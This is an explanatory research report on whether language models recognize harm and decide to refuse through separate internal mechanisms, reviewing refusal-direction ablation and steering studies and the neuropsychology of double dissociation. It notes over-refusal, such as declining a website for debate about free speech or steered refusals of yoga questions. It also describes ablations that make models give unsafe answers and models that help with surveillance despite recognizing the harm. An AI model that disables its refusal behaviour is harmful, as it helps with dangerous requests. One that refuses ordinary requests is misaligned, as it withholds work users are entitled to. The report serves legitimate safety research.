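# Can recognizing harm and deciding to refuse be shown to be separate mechanisms in language models?

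## How language models refuse and how researchers intervene inside them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as one for help secretly filming someone. In the everyday account of a refusal, the model recognizes that the request could cause harm (harm recognition) and therefore declines it (refusal). It is an open question whether these are separate mechanisms inside the model, each able to fail while the other still works, or a single mechanism.

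In their behaviour, models often recognize harm without refusing, or refuse without recognizing harm. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, gave nine models 2,902 harmful spoken requests, each paired with a short first-person video. They recorded whether each model refused, and used separate questions to test whether it could identify the user's intention and the harm that would follow. When a user asked for help secretly recording another person, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the intention, the victim and the loss of privacy, but helped anyway. Baichuan-Omni 1.5, a smaller open model, refused the same request and then rated it harmless. Overall, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they had understood and 24.4% of the rest. Part of this mismatch between recognition and refusal may come from models mishearing requests, since a request counted as understood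 only if the model also identified the intended action correctly, and Baichuan was one of two models that often got the action wrong.

For *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 140 scenarios in two versions, one asking a model to identify a harm and the other asking it to help commit that harm. Bugaud gave both versions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models both identified the harm well and gave substantial help with it in anywhere from 4% of cases (for human trafficking) to 79% (for surveillance). Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped far less, between 0.2% and 12.6% of the time on average, but Bugaud accessed them through a commercial product that had its own safeguards.

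The opposite error, refusing harmless requests, is just as familiar. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected many such refusals from 21 open-weight models. Meta's Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to help a user set up a website for debate about freedom of speech. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they help with harmful ones (r = −0.032). If a single level of caution controlled both, the models that refuse harmless requests most often should also help least with harmful ones.

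These findings do not settle what happens inside any one model. Bugaud's requests for help did not ask the model to assess the harm, and in the fields where models helped most, such as surveillance, Bugaud often worded the requests as engineering tasks. The models may recognize harm only when a question draws attention to it, in which case they helped because they had not recognized the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that developers need more or better safety data if a model has lost the harm signal, but need to repair how the model uses the signal if it is intact. Developers cannot distinguish these two faults by refusal rates. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can still recognize harm when they fail to refuse. If so, developers could use a model's internal states to catch dangerous requests it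 would have answered, and to spot needless refusals where those states show no recognition of harm.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for the model (2,048 in one small model, thousands more in large ones). The vector starts as a stored entry for that token and then passes through a stack of layers.

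Each layer adds to each token's vector twice. Attention heads first add information from the vectors of earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block adds the result of further computation on that token's vector alone. Researchers call this running total the token's residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

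Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?" the vector at "kill" cannot contain information about the word "Python", which comes later. Researchers usually measure harm recognition at the last token of the request because it is the first position where the whole request is available.

A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so some markers sit between the end of the request and the start of the answer. These markers mean little in themselves, but they have residual streams like any other token, and attention heads can write into them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) places the refusal decision at the marker where the template ends and the answer begins. In four open models,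 the internal states at that point varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at tokens that carry content. It is therefore natural to look for recognition of harm at the end of the request and for the refusal decision at the last markers before the answer.

### How training teaches refusal

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Developers teach the model to refuse by including examples that pair harmful requests with answers that decline. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes an open recipe that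 includes 50,000 examples from one safety dataset and 10,983 from another that covers non-compliance more broadly.

Training can greatly reduce how often a model responds unsafely to harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training. On a set of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0%. Preference optimization raised it again, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%.

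However, models have some ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, and some tendency to refuse, before the post-training meant to teach both. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the same base model, with no chat template, refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 5.5% of the safe ones, which are worded to resemble unsafe prompts.

The training method also affects which requests a model refuses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained the same base models in different ways. After plain supervised fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B refused 36.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When the training examples also included reasoning about whether the request was harmful, it refused 0.8% of those safe prompts. It also gave fewer harmful answers on a separate test (7.9%, compared with 31.0% after plain fine-tuning).

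In a commercial product, some refusals can come from a separate classifier that stops the request before it reaches the model, or from a filter that blocks the model's answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a classifier accounted for 73.7% of the apparent refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5 on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Experiments on a model's internal states can explain only the refusals that the model itself writes.

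### Directions, probes and interventions

Most of these experiments rest on a simple calculation. Researchers run the model on a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones, recording its internal state at the same layer and token position each time. They then average the states in each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector, called a difference of means, points from the typical harmless state to the typical harmful one. The line along which it points is called a direction.

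Suppose that an internal state had two numbers instead of thousands, and that six requests produced these:

| Request | Internal state | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Harmful C | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| Harmless D | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Harmless E | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| Harmless F | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

The harmful states average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction. Multiplying each coordinate of a state by the matching coordinate of this vector and adding the products gives how far the state lies along that direction. For request A, this is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4.

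A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to such states. Here a cut-off at 3.9, halfway between the two groups' average scores, sorts all six requests correctly. A successful probe shows that simple arithmetic can extract the information from the states, whether or not the model uses it. This limitation matters because Reblitz-Richardson's probe read moral content from OLMo 3 with perfect accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, including some from before any post-training.

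Ablation removes something, such as a component of the network or a direction, and is the counterpart of a brain lesion in neuropsychology. Ablating the toy direction from request A means subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 5), which leaves (0.16, −0.12), a state that scores zero. If a behaviour stops after an ablation, it depended on something the ablation removed, at least in that model and on those inputs.

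Steering adds a direction to the model's internal states. Adding the difference of means, (3, 4), to request D at (1, 0) moves it to (4, 4), well inside the harmful region, without changing the words of the request. If steering produces a behaviour, then shifting the internal states in that direction is enough to cause it, though the model may ordinarily produce the behaviour in another way.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two requests and copy the internal state at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second. If the model's behaviour in the second run shifts towards its behaviour in the first, the copied state carries at least part of what made the runs differ.

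### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), shaped much of this work. They examined 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the template tokens, and kept the candidate with the cleanest effect on refusal.

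Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. Ablation barely affected other abilities. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 79.9 on a broad knowledge test before ablation and 79.8 after. General damage to the models is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in refusals, though accuracy on a test about common falsehoods fell in every model family.

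Later work has narrowed the claim. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including replies to requests that lack necessary information or exceed what the model can do. The directions differed, yet steering along any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation was more selective. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the kinds unrelated to safety, so the direction Arditi and colleagues found does not account for every refusal.

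The steering direction could represent harm or refusal on grounds of harm. In one example, a steered model declined to list the benefits of yoga and explained that yoga could be dangerous. This seems to suggest that the direction represents harm, but a model whose training refusals mostly mention danger may give that explanation whenever something pushes it to refuse, without making any judgment about yoga.

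The refusal direction's development during training seems to support interpreting it as a signal for refusal rather than for harm. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning but not in the base model. Labunets attributes the direction's concentration partly to repetition in the training data, because when many refusals open with the same word, training pushes the internal states the same way each time. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson compared the finished refusal direction with its nearest counterpart in the base model by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would allow. So post-training largely builds this direction, though it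 could still have built a new harm signal that refusal depends on.

The interventions also don't establish whether the direction represents harm or refusal. If it represented only harm, and the model refused whatever it registered as harmful, ablating the direction would still stop refusals and adding it would still cause them, as Arditi and colleagues observed. They left the question open, writing that their directions "could represent other concepts such as 'harm' or 'danger'".

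Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared the average state for harmful requests that the model refused with the average for harmless requests that it accepted, so the comparison could not separate harm from refusal. The toy data have the same flaw. If the first number in each state tracked harm and the second tracked the coming refusal, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would blend the two, and nothing in the six requests would reveal it. A harmful request that the model is about to answer might have the state (4, 1) and score 3.2, below the cut-off, so the probe would pass it as harmless. A harmless request that the model is about to refuse might have the state (1, 5) and score 4.6, so the probe would flag it as harmful. Researchers need requests of these two mismatched kinds to tell which property a direction follows.

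## What counts as recognizing harm and what counts as refusing

Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They checked whether the model's internal states for these requests were closer to its states for refused harmful requests or for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness, so those for answered harmful requests were close to those for refused harmful ones. At the last token before the response, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those for answered harmful requests were close to those for answered harmless ones.

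This pattern suggests that the model recognizes harm at the first position and settles on refusal at the second. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the states at the second position might also track the model's judgment of harm, which can be wrong. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless, it would answer it, and its state would lie near those of harmless requests. The researchers' labels can't rule this out because they record whether a request is harmful, not whether the model judges it to be.

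### What a harm probe detects

Harm recognition means that a model internally registers that a request could cause harm. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they rely on indirect measures, which may not agree: whether a probe can decode harm from the model's internal states, whether later computation uses that information, whether the model answers correctly when asked if a request could cause harm, and whether it makes broader judgments about right and wrong.

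*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) equates recognition with decodability, meaning that a linear probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It treats how strongly an internal state supports refusal as a separate quantity. Harm was already decodable in base models, but the feed-forward blocks in the instruction-tuned versions pushed more strongly and specifically towards refusal.

High probe accuracy can come from vocabulary alone. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace computed directions from harmless to harmful requests at each of 39 checkpoints from the training of OLMo 3 7B. They scored the directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The scores were already around 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. A network with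 random parameters can't recognize harm, but its states still reflect which words a request contains, and harmful requests tend to contain different words than harmless ones.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model paraphrase the test requests. The early scores dropped to between about 0.6 and 0.8, but scores were high again by the post-training checkpoints. The finished model's states therefore seem to contain more than word cues.

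*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe may learn the task on its own. The standard check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, and if it does nearly as well on those, its success at detecting harm is weak evidence about the model.

### Why decodable does not mean used

Suppose a model's internal state has two numbers, both high when a request is harmful, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the second number exceeds 3. A harmful request gives the state (5, 5), and a probe that reads only the first number detects the harm. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 5), and the model still refuses, so the refusal doesn't depend on the number the probe reads. Setting the second number to zero instead gives (5, 0), and the model complies even though the probe still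 detects harm.

The intervention behind that last result removed the only harm information the model was using. The result looks like intact recognition with broken refusal because the probe picked up a copy of that information that had no influence on the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such copies as "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation may never access.

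Real networks behave this way too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the tokens that represented the objects, but patching those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching these tokens did change the answer, although probes could decode little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state does not affect a behaviour.

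The gap also varies between language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used the internal states of four models to decode which broader category a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, the directions that carried this information also influenced word predictions fairly strongly. In Qwen3 14B, the information was often about as easy to decode, but its directions influenced predictions only weakly. A link between decodable information about harm and refusal in one model might likewise be missing in another.

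Researchers have to intervene on information to find out whether a model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this approach to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They removed the information a probe had identified and found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much that information matters to the model's behaviour. The removal has to be complete, because a surviving copy could sustain the behaviour, and selective, because damage to unrelated information could also change it.

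A model may use information that does not decide its answer. *SafeDepth* (2026) tested a model on 200 harmful prompts. For 62 of them, the internal state at layer 20 was already on the dangerous side of a probe's boundary, yet the model gave a harmful answer. The danger signal did not control those answers. It may have had no effect, or it may have pushed the model towards refusal but been outweighed by a stronger influence. In the second case, the model used its recognition of harm even though it did not refuse.

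### Explicit answers and moral judgment

Asking the model whether a prompt is harmful avoids some of these difficulties. Zhao and colleagues used the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" A correct answer shows that harm information can reach the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model would have registered the harm without being asked. Bugaud's paired scenarios raised the same worry.

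A wrong or missing answer can also mislead. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests four abilities separately: generating harmful content, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting that it is. The researchers disabled small sets of parameters and measured each ability with its own prompts and scoring method. Some of the damaged models began to refuse even when the prompt only asked them to explain or detect harm. When the researchers prevented those refusals, both abilities were largely intact. Scoring the refusals as wrong answers would have made it look as if the damage had impaired recognition.

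Moral judgment is broader than harm recognition. A model may judge that breaking a promise is wrong without detecting danger in a request for help with an apology. To test how far the two overlap in OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson patched internal states between the requests in 42 matched pairs, first in full and then only along 16 directions associated with moral content. The restricted patch reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on an internal signal for moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on the refusal signal. A patch along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full patch's effect on refusal.

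Refusal in OLMo 3 seems to draw on narrower information than moral judgment does, though with only 42 pairs the size of the gap is uncertain. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment. Whether a test of moral judgment is a reasonable stand-in for harm recognition may therefore depend on the model.

The everyday account, that a model refuses because it recognizes harm, implies that the model uses information about harm to decide whether to refuse. Probes and direct questions are evidence for this, but a model can pass either test without using the information in that decision.

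### Refusal words, deflections and useless answers

In this report, refusal means declining to do what the user asked, for any reason. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, only for refusals made "to maintain safety and ethical standards". That suits a study of content moderation, but here it would assume part of the answer, because it would make refusing without assessing harm impossible by definition.

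The simplest way to count refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but the phrases models use to refuse change over time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. A search for apologies would have missed nearly all of the newer refusals.

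Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of counting refusals, phrase matching and a guard model, which is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. On safe prompts, the guard model usually found fewer refusals by fine-tuned models than phrase matching did. For the base model it found more (3.2% versus 0.4%), probably because base models don't reliably refuse in the standard phrases. Because training also teaches these phrases, phrase matching can exaggerate how much training changes refusal.

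An intervention inside the model can have the same effect on the count. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, gave Gemma 2 9B 20 prompts about itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They then removed 250 internal features associated with such prompts. By phrase matching, refusals fell from 100% to 35%. A language model that judged the answers found a much smaller change:

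| Type of answer | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Much of the apparent loss of refusal after the removal was a change in wording, since 90% of the answers were still refusals or deflections. The average compliance score rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, which could be chance.

Deflection is common outside the laboratory too. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, omitting information or substituting a state-aligned account. None of these needs a refusal phrase, so the paper used a language model to judge responses, with twelve categories of refusal.

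Li and colleagues scored what a model did rather than what it said it would do. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of the prompts, partially with 4% and not at all with the rest. Among the non-compliant replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's rules and 1% claimed a lack of ability.

These stated reasons are poor evidence of what caused a refusal. When Khindkar and Povarova added a harm direction to the model's states as it responded to ten prompts about itself, the model still mostly refused, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. The added direction may have made the model recognize harm in a harmless question, or it may have changed only the wording of the refusal.

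A model can also fail to help without declining. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers that four smaller models gave in tests in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals of the task. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. Declining because of the language is refusal in the broad sense, though not on grounds of harm. Trying and failing is not refusal, but a score based on how harmful the answer is would count both as safety successes. When Orgad and colleagues damaged a model's ability to generate harmful content and also prevented it from refusing, it often produced incoherent text, which scored low for harm although the model had not refused.

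### The dispute over whether "No" is a refusal

Zhao and colleagues also counted refusals by matching words. In one experiment, this led to a dispute about what their refusal direction does. They added the question about harm to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model and plotted its "refusal rate".

On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on their post about the work asked whether this rate was just the share of "No" answers. If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, because a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. The reader added that this did not undermine the experiment's main purpose of showing that the two directions have different effects.

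The authors confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. They suggested that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by producing certain words, and that the refusal direction mostly carries the signal for producing them. They conceded that its effect may be something "more shallow" than the reader's "true refusal". Zhao and colleagues likewise wrote in their conference slides that the direction "directly triggers" words that express refusal. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". The authors expected that the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give a reply similar to "No".

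A model that answers "No" when told to choose between "No" and "Certainly" has done what the user asked, so its "No" is not a refusal. If the refusal direction acts mainly on refusal words, then showing that it differs from the harm direction only separates recognizing harm from producing those words. The model could still decide to refuse elsewhere, and that decision could depend on recognizing harm.

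Some evidence suggests that refusal directions affect more than a response's wording. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal directions they had found, the models gave unsafe answers instead of refusing in different words. But an answer that opens with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal, so a direction that controlled only the opening words could still change whether the user gets help.

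### Four hard cases

"How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a computer program. A model that refuses to answer may have wrongly registered a danger and refused for that reason, in which case recognition and refusal worked together and both went wrong. Or it may have refused without registering any danger, which would help to show that they are separate. A probe that reacts to the word "kill" can't distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless requests lay near other harmless requests at the last token, which favours refusal without recognition, unless the misjudgment arose at a later token.

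A model that gives dangerous instructions after a warning has not refused. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, told the language model that labelled their 7,376 test answers to count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) also separates answers with warnings from direct refusals. Giving the instructions with a warning suggests that the model recognized the harm but didn't refuse, though it might add warnings out of habit. A model can also give only a warning. After one of Khindkar and Povarova's ablations, some answers changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to "This is a dangerous request" but still withheld the instructions. Those answers are refusals, though a search for "I cannot" would miss them.

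A text-only model that declines to make a phone call has refused without recognizing harm, but only because the request was harmless, so this doesn't show that a model can refuse a dangerous request without recognizing the danger. Li and colleagues' category for lack of ability is based on what the model claims, so it would include a model that falsely says it can't help with a dangerous request. Lee and Kondor treat a response that asks for missing information as neither refusal nor compliance.

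Measures of recognition can disagree about fiction. If a novelist asks for a murder scene, a probe trained on violent requests may detect harm, and a model asked to judge the killing will call it wrong. The same model may correctly answer no when asked whether the request could cause harm. Lee and Kondor classify refusal by what the answer contains. A story that includes dangerous instructions counts as compliance, just as the instructions would on their own. An answer that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable details counts as refusal. Li and colleagues' scheme, which depends on how much of the requested text the model delivered, could classify that answer as partial or even full compliance. The two schemes could therefore disagree about whether the same intervention had damaged refusal.

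| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Probe for harm | Whether the model uses the information, and whether the probe tracks harm or only vocabulary |
| Removing or patching harm information | Copies of the information left in place, and damage to unrelated information |
| Asking whether a request could cause harm | Whether the model registers harm when nobody asks, and recognition hidden by a refusal to answer |
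| Test of moral judgment | Harm information that refusal uses but moral judgment does not |
| Matching refusal phrases | Deflections and refusals in new wording, and the difference between a refusal and a "No" that answers the question |
| Rating how harmful the answer is | The difference between declining and trying but failing |
| Judging whether the model did the task | Why the model did not do it |
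| Reason the model gives | What actually caused the refusal |

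## The argument from double dissociation to separate mechanisms

If researchers could measure both harm recognition and refusal reliably, they could damage a model in different ways and check whether each ability survives the loss of the other. Neuropsychologists have used this reasoning to study people with brain injuries for decades, and they still disagree about how much such results establish.

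An injury that impairs two abilities together produces an association. The abilities may depend on the same part of the mind, or on separate parts that happen to lie so close together in the brain that most injuries damage both.

A one-way dissociation, in which an injury impairs one ability and spares another, does not establish that the two depend on separate parts, because the impaired ability may simply be harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who studied rats that had learned to run mazes. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but it could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore do badly in the complex maze and manage the simpler one, even if both habits depended on the same tissue.

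The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber raised the same worry about people in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might be specialized for vision, or they might serve both senses, with vision failing first. Teuber wrote that the result "might indicate merely that visual discrimination is more vulnerable to temporal lesions".

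Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, which he called a double dissociation. For example, one patient has trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, while another, with a lesion elsewhere, has the reverse problem. If vision were merely more fragile than touch, we would not expect to find the second patient.

Teuber required different lesion sites because he wanted to know where in the brain each function was located. Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged in the 1960s, uses brain injuries to study how the mind is organized. It dropped this requirement, so two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation wherever their injuries are. The conclusion also changed, from separate places in the brain to separate components of the mind.

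### Patients HM and KF

The best-known example in cognitive neuropsychology concerns two patients with opposite memory problems. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from one of them, HM, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards HM could not form new long-term memories of facts or events. He could still recall events from before the operation and learn new skills, according to *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*. He could also keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. Davies reports that on a digit span test HM could repeat six digits immediately after hearing them, and five in reverse order, so his short-term memory was intact.

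*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, a 28-year-old man who had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. KF could repeat a single digit without error, but he correctly repeated only 12 of 20 two-digit strings, 6 of 20 three-digit strings and 1 of 20 four-digit strings. He had similar trouble with letters and unrelated words.

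Yet KF learned new material about as well as other people. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.72 for healthy people in their twenties. When he heard a list of ten words repeatedly, he could recall all ten after seven attempts, while healthy people needed nine on average. Two months later he still remembered seven of them.

*Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) describes the dominant theory at the time, which psychologists called the modal model. In this model, information passes from the senses into a short-term store and from there into long-term memory. HM fits the model because long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something more, which the surgery could have removed. KF does not fit, because damage to the short-term store should also have kept information from reaching long-term memory.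 Tim Shallice later recalled that when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this description of KF, he told her it was "theoretically impossible".

Even if a short-term store with room for only one or two words could still pass them on one at a time, under the modal model KF should have learned the ten-word list slowly, and he did not. The short-term store was also supposed to support reasoning and comprehension, so damage to it should have caused much wider problems than KF had. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called the work on KF the "most devastating evidence" against this view of the store. Psychologists moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store for spoken words.

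The two cases together also rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that a single damaged memory system fails at whichever task is more demanding. HM's results would require long-term memory to be more demanding than immediate repetition, and KF's would require the reverse.

### The premises of the argument

Stated in full, the argument from two such patients to separate parts needs five premises:

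1. Each task measures the ability that researchers take it to measure.
2. Each lesion is selective, so that no broader impairment explains the poor performance.
3. Damage removes parts of the system without adding to the rest or reorganizing it (subtractivity).
4. The intact system has stable parts, and both patients had the same ones before their injuries.
5. Separate parts explain the opposite patterns better than any rival explanation does.

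If two abilities show a double dissociation, each probably depends on some part that the other does not need. Two systems can share most of their parts and still produce a double dissociation, provided that each has at least one part of its own and an injury can damage that part alone.

Warrington and Shallice spent most of their paper on the second premise. KF might have failed to repeat digits because he misheard them, so they read him lists at one item per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular digit. He caught all 20 occurrences and made one false tap. He might also have had trouble speaking, so they let him answer by pointing to digits on a card. He got none of 20 three-digit strings right this way, fewer than when he spoke. Poor hearing and poor speech are therefore unlikely explanations. KF did have other impairments, including halting speech and spelling at the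 level of a six-year-old. In this argument, a lesion counts as selective if its other effects do not account for the result, and few real injuries meet a stricter standard.

The first premise is easy to overlook because a label such as "long-term memory" covers more than any one test. KF did better when he saw digits than when he heard them, so his injury had not impaired short-term memory in general. Baddeley describes a later patient, PV, with a similar and very pure deficit. PV learned pairs of words in her native Italian at a normal rate. But when researchers asked her to learn the Russian equivalents of eight Italian words, she had learned none by the time every healthy participant had learned all eight. The short-term store therefore seems to matter for one kind of long-term learning, that of unfamiliar word forms. If psychologists had tested only familiar words, they would have concluded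 that long-term learning did not need the store.

The third and fourth premises allow inferences from a damaged mind to a healthy one. If KF had developed a new way of learning words in the eleven years after his accident, his performance would be weak evidence of how anyone else learns them. A patient who compensates for a deficit by using intact parts in a new way is less of a problem, because those parts belonged to the system before the damage. Davies treats these premises as working assumptions of the field, which the patients' results do not establish.

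### Proof or best explanation

Teuber wrote that double dissociation is "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a region has a specific function. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, rejected this view in 1968, when he wrote of "the logical insufficiency of double dissociation for drawing an inference". He still thought the inference worth making, and in 1989 he called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

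Davies argues that no scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it, because a theory that explains the evidence has to go beyond it. Researchers who infer separate components from a double dissociation are using inference to the best explanation. They list the plausible explanations, compare how probable each is and how much it explains, and accept the best one for the time being. A new rival explanation can overturn the conclusion even if the patients' scores stay the same. Davies thinks computer simulations have helped the field by producing such rivals, including networks that show double dissociations without containing separate modules.

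The strength of the evidence then depends on how much more probable the double dissociation is if the parts are separate than if they are not. Bayes' theorem expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if there are two systems ÷ probability of the evidence if there is one)

Davies illustrates the calculation with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. If one system performs both tasks, suppose that two randomly chosen patients show a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two systems, suppose it is equally likely that both are spread over the whole brain and that each has a location of its own. When both are spread out, the probability is again 0.001. When each has its own location, it is 0.1 for patients with lesions in different places and 0 for patients with lesions in the same place. If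 those two cases are equally likely, the average is 0.05. The overall probability given two systems is therefore

½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.0255,

which is 25.5 times the probability given one system.

If researchers also know that the lesions are in different places, the probability given two systems rises to ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.0505, and the ratio rises to 50.5. So Teuber's requirement strengthens the evidence even when the question is about the mind rather than the brain. This gain depends on the two systems being laid out the same way in both patients. If the systems were as likely to have swapped places between patients as not, knowing the lesion sites would add nothing, and the ratio would fall back to 25.5.

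The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why even a large ratio is not proof. If other evidence had already made a single system 100 times as likely as two, a ratio of 25.5 would still leave the single system about four times as likely.

Some researchers still present double dissociations as proof. In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) studied ten patients to test whether short-term memory for words is separate from the processing of single words. Nine had poor memory spans but named pictures and understood single words normally or nearly so; two of them scored 18 out of 20 on naming, just below the test's normal range of 19 to 20. The tenth, HS, named only 10 of 20 pictures and matched only 14 of 20 spoken words to the right picture, yet she repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits correctly,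 compared with an average of 24 for the other nine. Bormann and colleagues called this "unequivocal evidence" that short-term and long-term memory are functionally independent.

The pattern is less clean than that phrase suggests, because HS's memory span was also impaired (healthy people repeated 55 of the 60 lists on average) and three of the other nine patients did not differ significantly from her on digits. Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer (2026), in *No evidence yet for functional independence of verbal short-term memory*, also objected to the inference itself. They argue that short-term memory relies on language, but that a language impairment should reduce memory span only if it affects the processes needed to repeat a list. Those processes may have been largely intact in HS, since she had repeated all 40 single words correctly in another test.

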